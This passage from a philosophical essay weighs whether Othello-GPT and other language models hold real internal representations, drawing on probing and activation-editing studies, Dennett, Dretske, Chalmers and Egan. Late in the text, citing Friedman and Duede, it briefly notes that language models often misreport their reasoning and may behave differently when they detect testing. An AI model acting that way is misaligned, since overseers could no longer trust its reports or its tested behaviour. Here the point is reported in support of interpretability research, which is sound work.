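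The argument about changing noise establishes that a structure can exist and act while the pattern it produces is no longer the best description of the data, or is no longer detectable at all. Dennett accepts this in the case of frame F, where the program printed bars, but the bars are not a real pattern in the result. He also accepts the converse, that bars can be a real pattern even if nothing in the process contained a rule for printing them. Compression is therefore a poor test for anyone who wants every real pattern to have a matching structure behind it. Fodor demanded such a structure, and Dennett wrote the 1991 paper to argue against that demand.

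## The realist reading: inner states that carry information and do causal work

Dennett imagines an instrument, a "syntactoscope", to show what would satisfy Fodor's demand for matching structures in the brain. It would detect symbols in a brain by their form alone, much as a person can sort Greek letters without knowing any Greek. Nobody has built one for brains, but researchers can read and change every activation in a trained network, so a realist can say that probes and interventions together amount to a syntactoscope for networks.

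On this view, Othello-GPT passes Fodor's test. It predicts moves as if it were keeping track of a board, and researchers found that its predictions depend on an internal encoding of the board. Fodor expected sentences in a language of thought, though, and the researchers found directions in activation space. He was also concerned with beliefs, which few people would attribute to Othello-GPT. A realist about encodings can disagree with him on both points and still require the pattern to be inside the system.

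Fodor also held that beliefs cause behavior and have determinate contents. The Othello experiments are good evidence that the board encoding is a real inner state with effects, but it is much harder to test whether the encoding has a determinate content.

### How researchers edited the board

In each of Li and colleagues' edits, the target board B′ differed in one square from the board that the probe had read. The step they repeated to adjust the activations x was

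x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same kind of step, except that training changes the weights and this procedure changes the activations. The best results came from starting at the fourth of the eight layers and repeating the edit at every later one. In one example, an edit at the fifth layer turned over the disc on C4, but the next layer turned it back. After the same edit at further layers, the disc kept its new colour.

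To score an edit, they compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it cannot.

| Edited boards | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
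| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two lists are equally long, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable boards had any errors. The test required only a small change, since the unedited predictions were wrong about just one or two moves per board. The edit nearly always corrected those moves without disturbing the rest.

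The unreachable boards are the more informative half of the test because no game leads to them, so the network cannot have stored what usually follows them. If its later layers matched whole positions against remembered ones, the edits should have worked worst on these boards, but they worked slightly better than on reachable ones. The later layers seem to combine information about separate squares. This need not mean that the network has a single general rule for legal moves, because each small region of an unreachable board may still resemble regions of boards from its training games.

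Nanda and colleagues could use vector addition to erase discs as well as turn them over. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes a version that edits only one layer. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also edited a single layer, using a new copy of the network trained on five million random games. In one example, he turned over two discs at once in the fourth layer. The network dropped the moves that had become illegal and gave the newly legal ones as much probability as the other legal moves. Single-layer edits are better evidence than edits that continue to the last layer, because an edit just before the output might change the predictions directly. After an edit in the fourth layer, the remaining layers still have to compute the consequences.

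*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* extends these results to chess, a harder game, and to records of real play. Besides editing the network's internal representation of the board, Karvonen decoded an estimate of the players' skill, which is not recorded in the list of moves, and found that adding a skill vector made the network play better. This matters to a realist because skill is a hidden cause of the moves and, unlike the position, cannot be deduced from them using the rules.

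### Where the edits fail

Baldwin also looked for cases where the method fails. In one position, changing the disc on A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped the disc on B2. The vectors for the two squares point in partly similar directions, so adding one also adds some of the other. Either the network does not keep the squares fully separate, or the probe has learned to use the disc on B2 as a clue to the disc on A1, which would improve the probe's accuracy. The failure still gives the realist reading some support, because the network's prediction was wrong for the intended board but right for the board that the probe decoded after the edit.

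Editing many squares one at a time would multiply these side effects, so Baldwin tried replacing the whole board in one step. A linear probe turns 512 activations into 192 numbers, three for each square. He ran this calculation backwards to turn a desired board into a full set of 512 activations, then used them to overwrite the network's own activations at that layer. This destroys any information there that the probe does not capture, but after an overwrite in the middle layers, the network still separated the legal moves of the new board from the illegal ones, though less cleanly than usual. Across about 28,000 such edits, the fourth and fifth layers gave the best results. If the overwrite came earlier, the network mostly reverted to the original board, and if it came later, the network lacked other information it needed to find the legal moves. This is probably the strongest single piece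 of evidence that the network relies mainly on the board encoding at that stage.

Other encodings were harder to control. A probe could identify with over 99% accuracy whether black or white was to move next. When Baldwin switched the encoded player in the first layer, the network rebuilt its encoding of the board to match, but made some mistakes, and two illegal moves appeared among its top predictions. He then trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the nearest legal move to it 80% of the time. A probe could identify the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but edits could not reverse the preference. At best, they changed the network's top prediction but left the previous one ranked above most other legal moves. Stronger edits made the network rate legal and illegal moves as almost equally likely. The edits also disturbed the board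 encoding, which later layers then repaired.

A probe for the favoured corner reached 93% even on a network that had never seen a biased game, because discs tend to pile up in the corner that a player prefers. Much of the 99% may therefore come from the board encoding, and the network may have no separate encoding of the favoured corner for an edit to change. High probe accuracy also doesn't show where an edit will work best. Baldwin's board probes were most accurate at the sixth layer, but overwriting worked best at earlier layers. A realist therefore has to show that each encoding affects the network's predictions, and sometimes has to show this for each stage of a game. Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network uses other circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game, when almost every empty square is legal and the network can often predict legal moves without the board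 encoding.

### What an encoding must do to count as a representation

The philosopher William Ramsey has objected to the loose use of "representation" in machine learning. If the word covers anything between input and output that affects the output, he thinks, a theory of mind built on it is "utterly vacuous". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the objection and proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state R of a system S to represent a feature z:

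- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, so that small changes in circumstances do not upset the behavior.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), which is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about R. It is above zero whenever R and z are statistically related, so carrying information is a very weak requirement. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because the person using the map to find a street does nothing that depends on the ink.

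Yetman uses probes to test the first two conditions and interventions to test the other two, and thinks Othello-GPT meets all four. The one-layer network in Hazineh and colleagues' experiments fails at least one, since its predictions do not depend on the board that a probe decodes from it. So the conditions exclude some encodings that a probe can decode.

The realist's conditions for representation exclude less than one might expect. The main alternative that Yetman considers is a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and can return only those outputs. Othello-GPT cannot be one, because it predicts legal moves in games with an opening absent from its training data. A critic might propose a fuzzier table, which sorts new inputs into buckets by their resemblance to old ones. Yetman replies that the buckets would themselves represent features of the input. That may be right,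 but "representation" would then cover nearly every way of generalising from examples, and an eliminativist could accept that networks generalise without seeing any reason to use the word.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply a stricter test that combines conditions from several rival theories of representation. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions.

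| Condition | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes decode the Othello board and, in other networks, grammatical features such as number and tense |
| These states cause the system's behavior | Edits to the board encoding change the predicted moves |
| The system uses them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | Networks keep track of the hidden states of a random process, and Llama-2 has an orderly encoding of places and dates |
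| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3 can extend a few examples of colour names to other parts of the colour scale |
| A process of selection produced them | Training favours weights that reduce prediction error |

Realists include the causal condition because of the familiar worry that a powerful enough probe might compute the board state itself from activations that record only the moves. The edits answer this worry well, at least for the network that Li and colleagues studied.

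The evidence about reasoning is less direct. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that Othello shows much about reasoning, because its rules resemble a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others. They put more weight on experiments by Shai and colleagues with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the current state, but can calculate how probable each state is. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities encoded in the activations of transformers, even where the possible combinations of probabilities form a fractal. The encoded probabilities closely match what an ideal observer would calculate, but this is better evidence that the network encodes the right probabilities than that it reasons with them as a person would.

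In the colour experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave the model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. According to Yetman, the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour scale, so that the individual pairs were unfamiliar but the relations between colours stayed the same, it scored 36%. The model had evidently picked up something about how colours are related. But this evidence is behavioural, and Yetman argues that behaviour alone cannot establish a representation. For example, someone who drives to a school by a new route may have a map, or may have found the way by trying every road.

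### Maps, jet streams and the Golden Gate Bridge

For Othello, there is some evidence that the network's internal structure matches the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, made a two-dimensional plot of the vectors that linear probes associate with the squares. Neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, roughly reproducing the board's grid. The network did not have to arrange them this way, since an ordinary program could store the squares anywhere in memory and calculate which ones are neighbours. They take the plot as one argument that the network represents the board.

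They also point out that they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement, and that Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid when they probed a network with random weights. Baldwin's results suggest another reason for caution. He too found that the vectors for neighbouring squares are similar, which made the edit to A1 spill over to B2. If this similarity arises because a probe can predict one disc from its neighbour, the grid may reflect Othello positions and the probes more than any map inside the network.

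Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet jet streams emerge from its calculations, and a classifier with enough information could find them. The sceptic argues that nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, which shows that the network stores it in a simple and orderly format, and that editing this stored board changes the network's predictions.

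The reply about edits only partly answers the comparison. If someone shifted the winds in a climate model to move a jet stream, the simulated weather would also change, roughly as meteorology predicts. The edits therefore show that the board encoding is at least as real and as active as a simulated jet stream. A realist needs more than the encoding's effects to show that it is about a board.

Evidence from large language models raises the same difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. This auxiliary network breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One direction was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it, and reached its highest values only then. When the researchers fixed this direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model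 described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as good evidence that the model has something that works like a concept of the bridge.

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is weaker evidence than the Othello edits. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour, so an edit can clearly fail. No comparable rule determines what a chatbot should say when its direction for the bridge is ten times too strong, and a state that merely made words about the bridge more likely might have had much the same effect.

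A reader can accept all of these arguments and still deny that the networks believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because a model's apparent goals often come from the user and can change with small changes in the wording of a prompt. Yetman leaves open whether the representations are about the world or only about text, and offers no account of what determines their content.

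### Vehicle and content

Realists make two claims about the state that a probe reads as "the disc on E6 is white". The claim about the vehicle is that the state exists in the network and affects its predictions. The claim about the content is that the state is about the disc on E6. Saying that an edit "changed what the network represents" conflates the two claims. Strictly, an edit changes some numbers, and other numbers change as a result. Fodor's syntactoscope would have had the same limitation, since it was meant to detect the form of symbols, not their meaning.

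This suggests an objection to the whole realist argument, which is that editing a vehicle shows only that the vehicle has an effect. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Fred Dretske's example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means "love". The meaning plays no part in shattering the glass, since the same sound would have shattered it if it had meant something else, and the same word at a lower pitch would not have. The vector for E6 may likewise have its effect without its meaning playing any part.

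A realist should concede that a network's calculations respond only to numbers. Brain cells, similarly, respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what the signals mean. If the objection showed that content never explains anything in a network, it would show the same about people. This reply challenges the objection, but it gives no reason to think that the network's states have content.

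The pattern of effects across many edits gives the realist a reason to describe Othello-GPT's encoding in terms of the board. When a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she sings doesn't help predict what happens to the glass. In Othello-GPT, the description "E6 is now black" is enough to predict which moves will gain or lose probability, while an observer would need a great deal of calculation to learn anything useful from the numbers in the vector for E6. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work by Yuan and Søgaard, who found similar board encodings in larger models with different architectures. A description in terms of the board covers all of these networks, although their activations differ. But an instrumentalist can agree that the description is useful and general, so the realist still has to show that the encoding's relation to the board helps explain why it has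 these effects.

Dretske's own answer to the problem, as Grzankowski presents it, separates two questions about a thermostat: why the boiler has just come on, and why the bending of a metal strip turns it on at all. The boiler has just come on because the strip bent and closed a circuit, which Dretske calls the triggering cause. The bending turns on the boiler because an engineer wired the strip in, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. This is the structuring cause, and it includes what the strip indicates. Suppose a state S reliably indicates a condition F, and a system comes to use S to produce some activity A because S indicates F. Then, on Dretske's view, S represents F, and its representing F helps explain why S causes A.

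An engineer recruits a thermostat's inner state to serve the engineer's purposes, so one could say that its meaning belongs to the engineer. Grzankowski contrasts this with an animal that learns to reach up when an inner state indicates that fruit is overhead. That state was recruited through the animal's rewards, and no designer gave it a meaning. He thinks machine learning could in principle produce the same kind of meaning. Engineers chose Othello-GPT's training objective, but none of them decided that a particular direction should stand for the disc on E6. Training connected that direction to certain predictions, and on the realist explanation, this connection reduced errors because the direction tracked the disc's colour.

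This is a better answer to the objection than pointing to the edits again. Edits to a finished network cannot complete the argument because they establish that S causes A, whereas Dretske's account concerns how S came to cause A. The relevant evidence comes from comparing networks with different training, as Li and colleagues did. For each square, they measured how much an edit to that square lowered the probability of the network's top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many distant squares mattered too, as one would expect if expert players' choices depend on the whole board. Each network therefore uses its board encoding in a way that fits what its training rewarded. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network also fits the account. Its activations indicate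 the board, but training did not recruit them to produce its predictions, so on Dretske's view they do not represent the board.

However, recruitment does not settle exactly what the encoding is about. A program generated the random games as lists of moves, with no physical discs. Throughout training, the state that indicated "the disc on E6 is mine" indicated equally well that the list of moves was one that, under the rules, leaves such a disc on E6. Each condition held whenever the other did, so training cannot have favoured one over the other.

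The realist can partly reply by citing the unreachable boards. After an edit that produces such a board, no list of moves fits the states of all the squares, yet the network predicts the moves that would be legal on that board. Its later layers therefore seem to use these states as a description of a position, whether or not any game could lead to it. A critic could still say that each state describes the list of moves and that the edit has made these descriptions contradict one another. That interpretation seems more strained, but the experiment does not rule it out.

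Which interpretation is right may not matter much for a board game, but it matters more for the encoding of cities in Llama-2. An encoding of how people write about Paris is different from an encoding of where Paris is, even if a probe can recover the map from either. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a similar worry about cats. They argue that cats cause people to write about them, and that this text shapes the network's activations. This causal chain shows that the activations could be about cats. But because the chain passes through text, a realist still has to explain why the activations represent cats rather than writing about cats.

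## The mildly realist reading: patterns in behaviour and patterns in activations

A mild realist like Dennett can start from what the network does, whereas a realist about encodings has to explain why an inner state is about a disc or a city. For the mild realist, the claim that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board could be true because it lets us predict the network's moves, whatever its activations look like.

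The mildly realist reading works only if we say which data contain the pattern. The games or text that a network learned from, its outputs and its activations all contain patterns, and a description that compresses one of these sets of data may be useless for another. In 2026 linguists and philosophers argued about this in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, using grammar as their example.

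### Grammar without a matching circuit

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) began the exchange. One of its examples is subject-verb agreement. Experimenters give a language model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would assign the higher probability to "is". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns the higher probability to the grammatical verb in all but a few test cases, while people produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

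GPT-2 therefore behaves as if it followed a rule about grammatical subjects. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that it contains such a neat rule. They expect a mixture of processes that corresponds only roughly to "subject" or "plural". They cite Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that a language model encodes being a subject as a matter of degree. In that encoding, the subject of "The dog chased the cat" is more subject-like than the subject of a passive sentence.

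Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion that grammar was a mistake and that a true theory would describe only the network. They use an example from Dennett about aliens who predict people's behavior using atomic physics. The aliens can work out that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that the person wants coffee. Their predictions are perfect, but each one takes an enormous calculation, and the aliens miss what different cases have in common. A theory of verb agreement that listed weights and activations and never mentioned subjects would have the same faults.

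Futrell and Mahowald's account has three levels. The lowest is the weights and activations, or the biology of a human speaker. The middle level consists of circuits that approximately compute features such as "singular" and "subject". The highest is the grammar, which describes speakers and networks alike, though with exceptions. Futrell and Mahowald want researchers to look for the circuits, but they hold that linguistic structure is real whether or not anyone finds the circuits. Some linguists object that people have an error-free competence underlying their mistakes, whereas a network has only error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that we observe only performance in people too, and that competence is itself a real pattern in that performance.

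They also argue that to predict the next token well, a network has to learn a compressed representation of the text so far, and that if grammar is a real pattern in text, it will be part of that representation. They borrow an example from Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, and anyone who notices the repeating 144 can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without doing the division.

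This argument is weaker than the one about aliens because it moves from a pattern in the data to a pattern in the network. A network that predicts well must exploit some regularity in its data, but it need not do so in the way we find shortest to describe. For example, a probe can decode the board from Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello network, but the network does not rely on that board. The board gives a very short description of the legal moves in the network's training games, but it apparently gets most of them right in some other way. We therefore need separate evidence for the pattern a network exploits in its data and for any pattern we find in the network.

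### In the language or in the head

In their commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman are sympathetic to the general approach, and Nefdt had already written a book that treats linguistic structure as a real pattern. They add that real patterns depend on the "modal structure" of whatever a theory describes, roughly the facts about what would happen in other circumstances. A model can capture this structure partially and approximately, and different models can capture different parts of it. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language in so far as they capture its modal structure.

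Futrell and Mahowald leave open whether the patterns are in what people say and write or in how people think. Formal linguists who follow Noam Chomsky want to explain the speaker's mind. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, so the patterns these models use so well may not be the ones in speakers' heads.

Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the levels. In Conway's Game of Life, the simple, exact rule is at the bottom and the complicated behavior of gliders emerges from it. Futrell and Mahowald put a complicated network at the bottom and a simple grammar on top. If the Game of Life is the right comparison, formal grammar should correspond to Conway's rule, as a kind of fundamental physics of language. Nefdt and Ladyman admit that the comparison is imperfect, because formal linguistics does not always deliver predictions as physics does.

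Futrell and Mahowald answer this objection in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries. They think beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief. Talk of beliefs is simple and predictive, but the underlying processes are extremely complicated. They think grammar is probably like this.

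This is a good answer about the levels, since Dennett's criterion doesn't require the lower level to be the simpler one, but it does less to settle where the pattern is. Othello shows that the same rules can be the mechanism of one system and a high-level pattern in another, because we know what produced the data. The program that generated the random games kept a board and applied a few exact rules, so the rules of Othello are the bottom level of that program, as Nefdt and Ladyman would expect. Nobody wrote those rules into Othello-GPT. In the network they are at most a short, slightly inaccurate summary of what 25 million parameters do, as Futrell and Mahowald would expect.

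We do not know whether something as simple as the Othello program produces what people say. This question is a large part of the disagreement between formal linguists and their critics. The success of a language model cannot settle it, because a network might learn to summarise either a simple mechanism or a complicated one, and in both cases its outputs could look as if a rule produced them.

### Patterns and procedures

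Raphaël Millière agrees with Futrell and Mahowald that grammar is a real pattern, but he thinks they claim too little. His commentary, *Keeping it real*, points out that many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns. Linguists usually treat a grammar as something more specific, a hypothesis about an algorithm, which is a sequence of steps that builds and transforms structures.

Two algorithms can have exactly the same outputs. In another of the commentaries, Philip Resnik gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can work upwards from the start of the sequence and another backwards from the requested number, and nobody could tell from the answers which program had produced them. If a theory of grammar is about the steps of the computation, a pattern in the outputs is not enough to confirm it.

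Millière would test for the steps with a method known as causal abstraction. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model. For verb agreement, it could have one variable for the number of the subject, which determines the form of the verb. The researcher then looks for a part of the network's activations that plays the role of this variable. The test is an "interchange intervention", which for the earlier example would work as follows:

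1. The network processes "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher notes that it favours "are".
2. It processes "The key to the cabinet", and the researcher records the part of the activations that supposedly encodes the subject's number.
3. The researcher runs the original sentence again, with the recorded activations in place of the corresponding ones.
4. If that part does encode the subject's number, the network should now favour "is".

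Across many sentences, the share of swaps that have the predicted result measures how well the algorithm fits the network. Millière acknowledges that any network could be said to implement any algorithm if the mapping from variables to activations were complicated enough. He would therefore allow only fairly simple mappings, such as linear ones, and require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions on unfamiliar inputs. These conditions resemble Millhouse's proposal that a pattern is less real the more complex the interpretation needed to find it.

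Futrell and Mahowald share Millière's enthusiasm for this research but expect less tidy answers. In their original article, they imagined a single neuron whose value is positive if and only if one word stands in a certain grammatical relation to another, but stressed that no experiment would ever give such a clean result. In their reply, they warn that a method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there. They also argue that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computed some function exactly, human brains would lack that competence too.

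In practice the two sides are close.

Millière's measure comes in degrees, so an algorithm could predict the results of 90% of swaps and miss the rest, much as a bar-code description misses some of the dots. A mild realist can accept that as a real pattern with noise. Millière adds a different kind of data, because swaps show what the network would do if its activations were different. No record of its ordinary outputs, however long, contains that information.

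### One position, predicted from outside and inside

Someone who knows the rules of Othello and the moves so far can predict Othello-GPT's output without looking inside the network. They work out the board position, find the legal moves and predict that the network will favour those moves. This is a simple form of the intentional stance, since it treats the network as if it knew the position and wanted to name a legal move.

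*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, defends this approach for large language models on the basis of behavior alone. It argues that developers train such a model to find a solution rather than programming one in, so knowing what they designed is little help in predicting what the model will do. A reader replies in a comment that the training process itself can be seen as the designer. We understand an image classifier well enough as something that training has shaped to sort images, without mentioning beliefs. The same is true of Othello-GPT in ordinary games, where "training shaped it to produce legal moves" makes the same predictions as "it knows the board and wants to make a legal move".

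The two descriptions diverge when the encoded board differs from the actual one. In Li and colleagues' version of Othello, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. It is now White's turn, and a researcher edits the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white again.

| | Board that follows from the moves | Board encoded after the edit |
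|---|---|---|
| Black discs | C5, D4, D5, E5 | C5, D4, E5 |
| White discs | E4 | D5, E4 |
| Legal moves for White | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

On the actual board, White can play C6 because that traps the black disc on D5. If D5 is white, C6 traps nothing, but D3 becomes legal because it traps the black disc on D4 between two white ones. B5 and F5 become legal in a similar way.

An observer who relies on the moves will predict C4, C6 and E6, each with a probability of about a third, while one who reads the encoded board will predict the five moves in the last column. The second prediction is more likely to be right, because Li and colleagues' edits also worked on boards that no game can reach. The encoded board is one of these, since every opening move leaves Black with four discs and White with one.

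If we suppose that the network takes D5 to be white, we can predict which illegal moves it will favour. The explanation that training shaped it to produce legal moves lets us say only that it has broken down. Attributing a false belief is therefore more useful than attributing a true one, because a true belief about the board adds nothing to what the rules and the moves already imply.

An outside observer who saw the network favour D3 could still infer what had gone wrong, because D3 can be legal in this position only if D5 is white. But they would have to see the output first, and many errors about the board do not affect it. In Baldwin's example, changing the disc on A1 should have made no difference to the legal moves. A probe can reveal such an error before the network produces any output, or when the output would not reveal it.

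If the network computes its predictions from the encoded board, the mistakes it makes without an edit should follow the same pattern. One could test this by collecting positions where the probe decodes the board incorrectly and checking whether the network's illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board. Baldwin's accidental change to B2 is encouraging, since the network's prediction fitted the decoded board, but an edit caused that error.

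For ordinary games, however, an inner description has very little left to explain. The network trained on random games gives an illegal top move about once in 10,000 predictions. Identifying each error takes about 13 bits, and naming the illegal move takes at most another 6. Baldwin's linear probe turns 512 activations into 192 numbers, so it has at least 98,304 weights. Even if each weight took only one bit to state, and the probe predicted every error, it would take more than 800,000 games to save as many bits as were needed to state its weights. For the network trained on championship games, which makes far more errors, the same calculation gives about 2,700 games.

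These figures cover only the network's top move, and there would be more to explain if they included the probabilities it gives to other moves. Still, they show that the best description depends heavily on which data are chosen. For outputs in ordinary games, the rules of Othello are the real pattern, and the encoded board adds almost nothing. But the encoded board is a much better description once the data include the results of edits. A mild realist can accept both patterns, but only the results of edits give a reason to say that one of them is inside the network.

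### Which evidence should lead

Large language models have no rulebook from which an observer could predict their behaviour, so it matters more which kind of evidence researchers rely on first. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would start with behaviour. They criticise a common method in which researchers list the features of a belief, look for an inner state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. One such list requires the states to be mostly true, to fit together, to occur across many topics and to guide what the system does.

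Friedman and Duede's main objection is that this method cannot distinguish belief from similar attitudes. Someone planning a building might accept the highest estimate of its cost, to be safe, without believing it. The estimate would guide their decisions just as a belief would. To tell the difference, we would have to see whether they still relied on it when less was at stake. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones does not test this. It might even be detecting something else, such as whether experts widely believe a sentence.

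Friedman and Duede also use Othello as an example. Probes gave very different results when researchers classified discs by player instead of by colour, which suggests to them that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. They are less convincing when they present the Othello results as early evidence that networks have a "truth direction", a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. The Othello probes read a disc's colour, and a network could encode colours without encoding anything as true.

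Friedman and Duede take their model from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers cannot understand brain circuits without studying behavior. One of their examples is fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals are mostly communication and that prey produces signals that reach only a small part of the body. When they tested these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

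Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training, instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and observing what changes. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Anyone deploying such a model would want to know this, whether or not it has beliefs.

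Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, would start with a system's internal computations. He goes back to a dispute from the 1970s about how to work out what a stranger believes and wants. Davidson's interpreter could use only the stranger's behavior, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger. Lewis's version was unrealistic for people, because nobody has that much information about a brain. But researchers can have nearly complete information about an AI system's computations, and Chalmers thinks they should use it.

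Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would keep a running list of another system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. To decide what belongs in the log, he draws on two principles common in theories of mental content. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the other is that what it represents depends on how the system uses it. Researchers can use probes to test whether a state carries the information and interventions to test whether the system uses it. Chalmers discusses an edit that changes a disc on E4 from black to white, and concludes that the resulting change in the network's moves makes a stronger case that the network has an attitude about the board.

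Chalmers uses "attitude" in a generalised sense that does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat could represent the temperature and have the goal of changing it. This lets him set aside the debate over whether AI systems have minds, but it also means an entry in the log would not show that a system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

In the position with D5, evidence from inside the network has the advantage because a log could record the error "D5 is white" before the network predicted a move, whereas a study of behavior could discover it only afterwards. Inside evidence can also separate networks that behave alike for different reasons, as Hazineh and colleagues did with their one-layer and four-layer networks. It may be the only safeguard when behavior misleads. Friedman and Duede themselves note that language models often misreport how they reached an answer, and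 that a system might act differently when it detects that someone is testing it. They also accept, as appropriate caution, that results from one context may not hold in another.

But a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. For each ordinary probe, they must choose a proposition in advance and have a set of cases in which they know whether it is true. This is easy for Othello but hard for most of what people write about. Chalmers describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues, who trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country, so that they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". He also points out that probes apply to states like belief, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities.

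Another of Chalmers's examples shows how easily a finding about a model's activations can be overinterpreted. Meng and colleagues located activations in a language model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. When researchers alter such a model to place the tower in Rome, it advises anyone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome. The altered model does not answer with the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", even though the edit looks like a change of belief. A log based on the edit alone would have recorded a belief that the tower is in Rome, and only further tests of behaviour revealed that the model applies it in one direction but not the other.

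In the Othello research, the network's behavior first gave researchers a reason to look for a representation of the board, because it predicted legal moves. But testing its moves could not have led them to replace "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", because the same moves are legal under either description. Nanda and colleagues found the simpler description by examining the network's activations. Friedman and Duede are right that the choice of labels affects what a probe finds, but here the activations also gave researchers a reason to change their labels.

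## Instrumentalist and fictionalist readings

An instrumentalist can accept that "mine" and "yours" describe what Nanda and colleagues found better than "black" and "white" do, and still regard both pairs of labels as the researchers' tools. On this view, people say that Othello-GPT represents a white disc on E6 because saying so helps them follow what the network is doing. The network would work the same way if nobody said it, and a long enough account could explain its predictions without the word "represents".

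The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind about neuroscience in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018). She is a realist about representational vehicles, but she thinks the content we assign to them depends partly on our purposes.

### What the layers of Othello-GPT compute

Egan begins with a machine that adds. One mapping picks out the vehicles by grouping the machine's physical states according to the differences that matter to how it works, so slightly different voltages might count as the same numeral. A second mapping gives the numerals content by assigning a number to each. The machine computes addition if states mapped to n and m cause a state mapped to n + m.

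Egan calls the causal account of a cognitive system the "theory proper". It specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the algorithm and inner structures involved, and the facts about the system's normal surroundings that make the function useful there. Those facts include reliable covariation between inner states and outer conditions. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails. She calls talk of representing edges, faces or flies an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to the ability people wanted to explain.

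We can state a function for Othello-GPT without mentioning a game. It starts with an eight-by-eight array of 0s, except that two of the four central entries are 1 and the other two are −1. Each input item specifies an entry that is 0, and that entry becomes 1. Every unbroken straight run of −1s between that entry and another 1 also changes to 1s, and then all the entries change sign. The output gives equal probability to each 0 that a straight run of −1s separates from a 1. If there is no such 0, all the signs change again.

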